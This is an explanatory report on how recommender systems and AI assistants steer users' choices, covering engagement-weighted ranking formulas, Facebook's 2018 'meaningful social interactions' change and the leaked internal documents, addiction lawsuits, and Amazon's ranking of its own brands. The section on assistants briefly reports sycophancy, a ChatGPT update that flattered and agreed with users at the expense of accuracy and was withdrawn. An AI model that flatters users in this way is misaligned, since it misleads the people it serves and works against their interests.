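# How commercial recommender systems and AI assistants steer the choices of large numbers of users

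## How feeds, shops and assistants choose what to show, and what firms gain from it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Social media feeds, online shops and streaming services all use recommender systems. An assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a conversational system built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Because it answers questions and gives advice, it also determines what a person sees first, or sees at all. Both kinds of system have an objective, which is the quantity their operator trains or tunes them to increase. The objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as benefit to the user. The most common proxy is engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return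 visits.

An operator steers users when it moves their choices towards an option it prefers, whether or not that option serves the users. Recommendations give operators a large opportunity to do this. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites a 2015 figure that recommendations influence about 80% of Netflix streaming, and a 2013 McKinsey estimate that they generate 35% of Amazon's sales. Both figures are old and probably overstate the causal effect, since some users would have found the same film or product on their own.

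### From candidates to a ranked list

Most large recommenders work in stages. X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published a description of its "For You" feed that shows them clearly. The system first gathers candidates from two pools: recent posts by accounts that the user follows, and posts from the rest of the network that lie close to the user's past activity in a learned numerical space. It discards duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A model then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines these estimates into one number:

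score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a comment. With both weights at 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first. If the operator raises the weight on comments to 15 and nothing else changes, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.79. B ranks first at any comment weight above 1.5. Facebook made this kind of change to its weights in 2018.

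Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by engagement*, believes that this formula, a weighted average of predicted engagement rates, forms the core of almost every platform with personalised recommendations, including YouTube and Netflix. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms. It also reports that platforms have no agreed method for finding the weights that would keep the most users over the long run, because testing many combinations takes many large, slow experiments.

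A shop can use the same method but include price in the score. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, give a simple version: score = v − αp, where v is the platform's estimate of what an item is worth to the user, p is its price, and α is a number the platform chooses. Suppose one kettle is worth 60 to a buyer and priced at 40, and another is worth 50 and priced at 25. If α is 0, the first kettle ranks higher, with a score of 60 against 50. If α is 1, the score equals the buyer's surplus, and the second ranks higher, with 25 against 20. Franck and Peitz show that α also reflects how much weight the platform gives to buyers' and sellers' gains. If it puts a weight λ on buyers' surplus and 1 − λ on sellers', and sellers' costs are equal, then α = 2 − 1/λ. So α is 1 when only buyers' surplus counts and 0 when both count equally. If sellers' surplus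 counts for more, α is negative, and a higher price moves an item up the list.

The predictions are based on users' past behaviour, which earlier recommendations have influenced. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, describe a loop in which the system shows items, users react, and their reactions become the next round of training data. An item that nobody sees gets no clicks, so popular and established products can keep their lead even when the platform aims only to serve its customers. The loop also allows preference shift, a change in what a user wants that is caused by what the system shows. This is hard to distinguish in click logs from a taste the user already had.

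### What "maximising engagement" can mean

Critics often say that a platform maximises engagement, and firms often deny it. Both can be right, because a firm has objectives at several levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four. The highest level is company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users. Next are team targets over six to twelve months, which teams check against a group of users who did not receive the new features. Launch decisions are the third level and are based on shorter trials, typically of one or two weeks. The lowest level is the scoring formula.

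The trials are A/B tests, in which the firm gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do. The length of a test can change which version looks better. Facebook removed some of the ranking penalties on low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered by three months. A firm that judged either change on two weeks of data would have chosen the version that was worse for the firm itself in the long run.

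### How an operator shapes an assistant

An assistant produces its answer word by word, usually without a ranked list that anyone could inspect. Its operator influences the answer in ways other than ranking.

During training, people or other models compare or grade sample answers, and the developer turns those judgements into a reward signal, a score used to make higher-rated responses more likely. Like a click, a rating is a proxy for usefulness, and a reader may rate an answer highly because it is correct or because it is pleasant to hear. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports that one update made the model "too agreeable", and that the company withdrew it and changed how it uses feedback.

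Operators also give the model instructions before a conversation starts, which users normally do not see. OpenAI's published rules for its models set out a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI first, then the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user. A travel company could tell its assistant to mention partner hotels first, and could change that instruction in minutes, for just one group of customers, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* points to a section headed "No other objectives", which states the company's intention to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit users. Readers of the document cannot test whether OpenAI acts on that intention.

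A/B tests help decide which version of an assistant reaches the public, and the result depends on what the tests measure. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees returning as a sign that the product is useful. People often do return for that reason, but they also return out of habit or because they enjoy the assistant's flattery, and a count of returns does not separate these reasons.

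### What the operator stands to gain

Advertising revenue grows with attention, commission grows with sales, and subscription revenue depends on people staying. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), by a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, gives the fullest list of motives. Its benchmark is independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend, and it names fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform away from that benchmark. The table lists these objectives by the names used in the paper, with a simple example of each.

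| Group | Objective | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetization | An outside seller ranks higher because its sales bring more commission |
| | Own-offer monetization | A shop puts its own brand of batteries first |
| | End-user surplus extraction | A user who seems willing to pay more sees dearer hotels |
| | Sponsored recommendation | A seller buys a place at the top |
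| | Advertising inventory generation | A feed favours formats that leave more room for advertisements |
| | Preference learning | A service tries an unfamiliar genre on a user to see what happens |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention | A video app favours series that bring viewers back |
| | Perception shaping | A few very cheap items near the top make a whole shop seem cheap |
| | Operational demand steering | Buyers see goods from an overfull warehouse |
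| | Ecosystem dependence | Suggested accessories work only with the firm's other devices |
| | Preserving the gateway | A hotel drops in the ranking after offering a lower price on its own website |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion | A campaign's message goes to the people it is likeliest to sway |
| | Ideological and social influence | The owner's political views get more reach |
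| | Welfare and public interest | Official health advice comes first in an epidemic |
| | Platform integrity and safety | Suspected scams sink |

Few users would object to the last two, so departing from independent advice is not wrong in itself. The list also shows that the question extends well beyond sponsored items, whose sellers pay, or would pay, a commission for their promotion. Franck and Peitz then compare the objectives with the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms may rank their own offers.

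Economic theory has no general answer to whether honest recommendations increase profits. In a model by Ng (2025), recommendations that reflect value for money increase price competition, which helps consumers but lowers the platform's revenue per transaction. Even a monopolist in this model prefers precise recommendations because they attract more demand, and competing platforms choose even greater precision. Precision falls when consumers search across several platforms or the system is overly complex. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), however, find conditions in *Inflated Recommendations* under which a monopolist recommends purchases that reduce welfare. These results concern incentives and do not show how any particular company behaves.

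Franck and Peitz stress that differences in ranking do not by themselves reveal what produced them. A shop's own batteries, for example, may come first because they earn the shop a better margin, or because they are cheap and arrive the next day. To establish the motive, an investigator needs internal documents, experiments, or a comparison in which the rival explanations would lead to different rankings.

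### The case for personalisation

No one can read through a catalogue of several million products. Franck and Peitz therefore treat selecting and ordering products as part of a platform's service, and reject the unfiltered list as a standard of comparison. Fletcher and colleagues add that people facing a very large choice tend to take whatever is most prominent, so a list that fits their tastes saves them effort and helps them avoid poor choices.

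Engagement carries information about what people value. The platform staff whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted found that effortful, deliberate acts, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking an item, are better predictors of whether a user will stay than likes are. People also use ranked feeds more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The chronological feeds also contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. That difference cannot be attributed entirely to engagement ranking, because the normal feeds also ranked items using separate measures of quality.

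An economist would call the extra hours a revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want. This often differs from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that users engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 compared posts' reach with users' survey answers. It found that posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two per cent, were less likely to be judged good for the world and more likely to be judged bad for it. One would expect this of any imperfect proxy, because the harder a system selects for high scores on it, the more it picks items that score well without serving the real aim.

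A click records what someone chose but not why, as Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues point out in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*. They gave a language model item descriptions and the reviews that Amazon and Goodreads users had written, and it predicted preferences about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. A firm can therefore now learn at scale what its users say they like, but whether to rank by that is a commercial decision. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) observe that most major recommenders still optimise one user's next recommendation, which significantly reduces long-term value.

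### Three kinds of opacity

"Opaque" covers three separate problems, and a remedy for one may leave the others untouched.

A firm may keep its recommender's objective secret. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi (2020) note in *Recommender systems and their ethical challenges* that firms guard the details of working recommenders as industrial secrets, which keeps independent researchers from assessing them. Researchers could assess them if firms disclosed those details fully and truthfully.

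The model may be hard to interpret even when the code is public. X has published its scoring formula, but it has also removed every hand-made feature and now relies on a large neural network for the predictions. Readers of the code can see that the likelihood of a reply affects a post's score, but they can't tell why the network predicts that a particular user will reply to a particular post. X's own engineers face much the same difficulty.

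Users cannot see the alternatives a system leaves out. A traveller who sees ten hotels does not know which others the system considered, or which were never candidates. An assistant that gives a single answer makes this worse, because the user has no second page of results to check. Zhu (2026), in *Position*, argues that choosing the candidates and evidence gives a system deeper control than ordering them does, and proposes that each user have their own software agent to gather evidence from several sources. Researchers study the problem with sock-puppet audits, in which outsiders use simulated accounts to observe what a system shows different users. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms, applies its strictest rules to the largest ones.

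More transparency does not necessarily help everyone. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026) models a platform whose customers can check a recommendation by spending some attention on it. If the platform can commit to a policy in advance, making checks easier can increase the number of false recommendations and leave consumers worse off. This can happen when some buyers are sophisticated and others are naive. Roughly, the sophisticated buyers check for themselves, and the platform gains more by exploiting the rest. If the platform in the model cannot commit in advance, easier checking never increases false recommendations.

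### Nudge, persuasion and manipulation

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein gave "nudge" its current meaning in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge is a feature of how choices are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or altering the incentives much. A default setting is the usual example, and the top position in a list is another. Since every list has a top, a shop cannot avoid nudging and can only choose which products to nudge people towards. Persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons or evidence that the other person can weigh and reject.

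Manipulation is harder to define. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote in 1986 that it perverts the way a person reaches decisions or forms preferences. Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the standards the manipulator thinks should govern them. Writing about online services in 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Michael Klenk disagrees. He argues that manipulators are careless because they choose a method for its effectiveness and do not mind whether it shows the other person any reasons.

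The legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Ryan Calo, also a legal scholar, warned in 2014 that firms that record and design every encounter with a customer can find and exploit that customer's particular biases. European law is based mainly on effects. The test in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is whether a practice distorts consumers' decisions, and the Digital Services Act forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

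Whether a system counts as manipulative, and what would fix it, depends on the account of manipulation used. A feed might learn from clicks alone to show anxious people alarming videos, without anyone at the firm planning it. On Noggle's account it is hard to find a manipulator here, because nobody was trying to lead anyone astray, but the case fits Klenk's account easily. A clear label removes the wrong if the wrong is concealment, but changes little if it is indifference to reasons. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* (Naudts, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) asks instead whose interests the optimisation serves. It argues that people, as citizens as well as consumers, have a legitimate claim to have the largest platforms respect their interests when designing that optimisation. It is easier to ask a company whose interests its system serves than whether it manipulates people, because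 the first question does not require a theory of the human mind.

### Small effects in large populations

If a change in ranking moves one per cent of users from one option to another, most of them will never notice, but on a platform with 100 million users that is one million people. A single ranking rule pushes everyone the same way on the same day, so its effects don't cancel out as the differing prejudices of a million shop assistants partly would. A shift of that size could decide a close contest, including some elections.

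Effects this small are also hard for outsiders to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in something that half the population does, a conventional experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group. Few university laboratories will ever recruit that many, though a large platform can do so in an afternoon. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move attitudes such as well-being or polarisation enough for typical experiments to measure. That finding rules out large effects in those experiments, but small ones remain possible.

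Multiplying an effect by the number of users can mislead, most often because people multiply the estimate and forget its uncertainty. If a study finds a change of one point with a margin of two points either way, the same arithmetic gives anything from one million fewer people to three million more. An average shift of one point on a 100-point measure of political feeling may come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving far, and neither means the platform has converted a million voters. The size of each person's loss also matters. If a million buyers each lose 20 cents on batteries, they lose $200,000 in total, which is a modest sum for a firm of that size.

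A deeper difficulty is that an experiment's results may not hold for a whole market. A trial changes the ranking for some users while sellers and authors carry on as before. When the ranking changes for everyone, sellers change their prices, new sellers enter, and authors learn what the feed promotes. Franck and Peitz point out that an estimate that allows for these responses can differ from one that holds the market fixed, and can even have the opposite sign.

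## Facebook's 2018 change to the news feed

Facebook's January 2018 overhaul of its News Feed shows unusually clearly how publishers and politicians respond to a new ranking, because many of the company's internal records about it are now public. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed them in 2021 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors (Hendrix, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*, 2021). Congress and a group of news organisations received redacted copies.

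### Two reasons for the change

Mosseri (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations, and would put friends and family ahead of public content. Because space in the feed is limited, publishers and businesses would lose reach, and those whose posts drew few comments could lose the most. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but cited research that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

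Facebook also had a business reason for the change, according to internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. Personal posts written for friends had been declining for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether. One data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", although its teams suspected that professionally made video was part of the cause.

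Both reasons may have been sincere. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A team built the first version in little more than a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents. An internal note of December 2017 set these points for the first half of 2018:

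| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 5 or 30 points depending on the kind. "Significant" mostly meant that the text contained at least five different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, and used the total as the feed's objective.

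A long comment from a stranger therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3). Ten strangers arguing under a news story, each with one long comment, would produce 90 points, while a holiday photo with 60 likes from friends would produce 60, if each friend's like counted as one point. A formula meant to bring friends together could thus favour a quarrel among strangers, because these weights were the same for kind and hostile comments.

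To set the weights, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The company also ran experiments in which some users' posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those users would write, so the weights partly reflected how well each action kept people posting. Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, objected that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested three versions before launch. She denied that MSI was a "sea change", since the feed already took account of likes, comments and shares.

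The change worked by the company's own measures, at least for a while. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to the internal note from November 2019 that Metz describes, MSI increased daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts of time spent may refer to different periods, or one may refer to Facebook as a whole and the other to the feed, but they leave it unclear whether people ended up spending less time on Facebook.

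According to the same note, Facebook found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits. Facebook made these decisions in response to usage, which fits poorly with the idea that it had put well-being first and accepted whatever happened to its traffic.

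### How publishers and parties adapted

Many publishers lost traffic in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, it fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post mocking white people, which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from readers attacking the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals, by contrast, had trouble spreading.

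Peretti had a commercial interest, but Facebook's researchers looked for the pattern themselves. They reported in a November 2018 memo that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains attracted more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. This is a correlation, and a provocative story may attract both clicks and hostile comments without one causing the other. The distinction hardly matters to a publisher deciding what to write next, because provocative stories do well either way.

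Political parties described a similar pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative, according to an internal Facebook report of April 2019. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). But Polskie Radio, citing NBC News, reported that extremist parties in several countries welcomed the reward for provocation.

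These are the parties' own accounts, and politicians who have become nastier have a motive to blame an algorithm. Still, admitting that it changed its posts to suit Facebook makes a party look bad, so the admission is more believable than an accusation against a rival would be. The 80% figure is one team's estimate, and no one appears to have checked it against a count of the posts.

Data from outside Facebook point in the same direction but do not establish the cause. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics had risen on Facebook a year after the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a 2022 paper on local party pages in the United States. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts had doubled relative to Democratic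 ones, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. The researchers considered the ranking change a possible cause but found it difficult to be sure.

More recently, *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the 2018 update caused an immediate, large and lasting increase in the political share of people's feeds. The paper's explanation is that Facebook cut content from public pages in general, but political posts survived because they start arguments. This is close to Peretti's complaint, though the increase does not show that the public became angrier.

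### The fixes, and what they were allowed to cost

Facebook staff proposed several remedies, and the company's response to each shows how it weighed engagement against harm. The best known concerns the angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021), that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. The weight therefore predates MSI and applied equally to "love". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's headline for making it seem that Facebook had singled out anger.

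In 2018 Facebook cut the value of all the reactions to four points. The next year its data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material or low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the reactions different values, but at the last minute the company dropped the plan to do so worldwide. An employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out" in the decision not to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 Facebook reduced all the reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Metz reports that the final proposal followed a discussion with the communications team about whether zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

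After Facebook cut the angry emoji's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. Activity may have stayed the same partly because there were few angry clicks, at 429 million a week against 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. At four points each, the angry clicks made up about 1.6% of the points from those three reactions, so Facebook could discard them with almost no effect on the total. It took more than a year to do so after its researchers raised the problem.

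Reshares were a harder case because they contributed more to the total. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. She wrote of the meeting that he was willing to test the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

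Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for well-being. Two years later, it was using MSI to limit how far it would go to reduce harm, even though the harm came partly from the way it calculated MSI.

Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, argue from other leaked documents that Facebook also abandoned changes for political reasons. Facebook denied holding back changes because of their effect on any one party.

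Some fixes failed because of how Facebook scored posts. Facebook might halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half that score was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) examined more than five million posts from 40 news organisations and found that Facebook's ranking changes had made news less visible.

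### Meta's reply

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, rejected the conclusions that journalists drew from the documents. Zuckerberg responded in a message to staff, which GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* (2021) prints in full. He wrote that the company had made the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook, because research suggested the change was right for their well-being, and asked whether a company that put profits over people would do that. He added that advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content, and that polarisation had stayed flat or fallen in many countries where people use social media as heavily as Americans do.

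Facebook (2018) told investors on 31 January that it had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* points out that this fall, of about 5%, came in the last three months of 2017, from measures such as showing fewer viral videos. It was therefore not an effect of the change announced in January. The fall amounts to about two minutes a day for each of 1.4 billion daily users, and the company's revenue that quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier. A firm can lose some viewing time and still gain if people come back more often, which is what the August 2018 tests of MSI mostly found.

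Zuckerberg's point about other countries is a fair objection to blaming Facebook for polarisation in general. The internal researchers had made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that political parties and publishers had noticed.

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of picking quotations that made complicated questions look simple. He argued that a company may reject a researcher's idea because its drawbacks are too great, without ignoring the research. This argument has some merit. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former member of Facebook's safety staff says outsiders easily misread the leaks because they do not know that employees habitually post opinions internally. One leaked presentation from 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", argues that ranked feeds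 devalue friendship, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed with it in the comments.

A dated memo proves that somebody at Facebook knew of a problem by that date, and Stepanov's note is good evidence of how the company made one decision, but neither measures how much the ranking changed users. The press accounts report less misinformation after the angry emoji lost its weight, but give no figure. Haugen's selection of documents may also leave out studies that found nothing. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which used Facebook's link data, concludes that working out the role of the weights would require more detailed information.

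### The suits over addictive design

Haugen's lawyers began with securities law, telling the SEC that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by saying that Facebook would emphasise meaningful interactions over engagement, Gizmodo reported. Families, school districts and US states have since sued over what the platforms did to young users.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, so those plaintiffs challenge the product's design rather than the posts. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California handling many of the cases, accepted this approach in part. She allowed claims over features such as weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. The platforms'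 free-speech defence succeeded more narrowly, against claims over the timing of notifications about their own content.

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The jury also found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users, according to Scripps News' *YouTube joins appeal for verdict that faulted them for social media addiction* (2026).

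Meta asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. This argument is hard to answer when it comes to ranking, because a feed can't be addictive without posts. Plaintiffs can reply that although users wrote the posts, the company ordered them to keep people on the platform. The judge let the verdict stand, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July, and YouTube appealed within days.

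The jury decided what had happened to one person. Whether social media harms young people on average is a separate question, and the Shorenstein Center at Harvard, which helped build a public archive of the Facebook documents, cites several studies that found little evidence of a link between social media use and mental health. These studies do not contradict the verdict, because some users can be seriously harmed even if the average effect is near zero, but Meta could use them in the next trial.

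The $6 million award itself is trivial for companies of this size. Facebook alone took in about that much every hour in the last quarter of 2017. But a thousand such verdicts would total $6 billion, more than Facebook's net profit for that quarter.

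## Paid placement and own products in Amazon's search results

Facebook's ranking formula put a value in points on each comment. An online shop can put actual money into its formula, because some sales earn it more than others. The simplest way is to add the shop's fee to its estimate of how well an item suits the shopper:

score = relevance + k × fee

The shop chooses k, which sets how much relevance it will give up for one more dollar in fees. Suppose item A has a relevance of 0.80 and earns the shop $2 per sale, while item B has a relevance of 0.70 and earns $12. If k is 0, A ranks first. B is 0.10 less relevant but earns $10 more, so it overtakes A once k exceeds 0.01. At k = 0.02, B scores 0.70 + 0.02 × 12 = 0.94 and A scores 0.80 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.84. The shopper sees only the order, and can't tell from it whether B ranks higher because it is a better match or because it earns the shop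 more.

There is a strong incentive to raise k. If relevance in this example were the chance that a shopper buys the top result, putting A first would earn an average of $1.60 per search, and putting B first would earn $8.40. The main restraint is that disappointed shoppers may go elsewhere, but that loss comes later and is harder to measure.

Raising revenue and benefiting consumers do not always conflict. Compiani et al. (2023) agree that a platform seeking short-term revenue should favour high-margin products. But the ranking they designed with data from the travel site Expedia produced more revenue and more benefit to consumers than Expedia's own. A shop with a mediocre ranking can therefore improve it for both itself and its customers before it has to choose between them.

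### What a high position does

Products near the top of search results sell more, but shops also try to put the products people want there, so sales figures alone cannot show how much position contributes. Expedia ran an experiment that randomized the order of hotels. Ursu (2018) used the results in *The Power of Rankings* to show that position affected which hotels people opened, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had opened its page.

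Position still affects sales, because people seldom book a hotel they haven't opened. Suppose 10% of users open the top hotel, 5% open the tenth, and 4% of those who open either hotel book it. Among 10,000 users, the top hotel gets 40 bookings and the tenth gets 20, even though people who open them like them equally. A shop with a high k therefore influences customers mainly by changing which products they consider. Customers still judge the products they open, which limits how poor a product the shop can sell this way.

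Amazon's customers also look at only part of what a search returns. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) recorded the browsing of 184 frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States. They did not go past the first page in 72% of searches, and they saw only about half of the products on a full page.

A top slot does not guarantee a sale, especially when people already know what they want. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment, begun in September 2023, in which an app store randomly assigned users to see between one and six advertisements at the top of their search results. The five million users installed about 377,000 advertised apps and 15.5 million others, so advertisements accounted for only 2.4% of installations.

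### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells batteries, clothes and household goods under its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, next to competing products from other firms. Self-preferencing means treating the platform's own products better than comparable ones from rivals, so a high position in the search results does not prove it on its own.

The browsing data that Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay collected illustrate the problem. In searches that returned at least one Amazon brand, Amazon's products had an average position of 33, against 43 for the rest. But they were also cheaper, at $26 against $38, and had more than twice as many customer ratings. The economists therefore compared products within the same search and then allowed for price, ratings, delivery, stock and how closely the title matched the search words:

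| Type of product | Places gained, same search | Places gained, after allowing for product features |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Sponsored item | 7.1 | 6.6 |

More than a third of Amazon's apparent advantage thus reflected features that shoppers could see. The remainder was still over half the effect of paying for an advertisement, and ranged from 30% to 60% of that effect across all of Farronato and colleagues' checks. Well-known brands such as Duracell and Pampers had no clear advantage, so brand recognition alone is unlikely to explain Amazon's. However, the economists lacked Amazon's data on how often people click on and buy each product. If shoppers buy Amazon Basics unusually often, a ranking with no bias towards the company would still move those products up.

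Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, largely avoided this difficulty by looking for sudden changes in search position. A product's hidden appeal is unlikely to collapse in one month, so a sudden drop probably means that the way Amazon ranks products has changed. Waldfogel ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024 and collected more than eight million listings. In October 2023, Amazon's brands fell about ten places relative to other products, while other major brands kept their positions.

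About three quarters of the change came from Amazon including a smaller share of its available own-brand products in the results. The share that appeared in the top 150 or so fell from nearly 55% to roughly 45%. Amazon was closing some of its brands at the time, but Waldfogel counted only products still on sale.

The European Commission had designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act on 6 September. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, sued the company later that month. The timing suggests that Amazon responded to this pressure, although the same drop occurred in countries where neither authority has power. Amazon told the Commission in March 2024 that its ranking models ignore whether a product is its own, and that it has no incentive to favour its products because doing so would risk customers' trust. Its description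 of the ranking may well have been accurate in March 2024, but it does not explain what changed the previous October.

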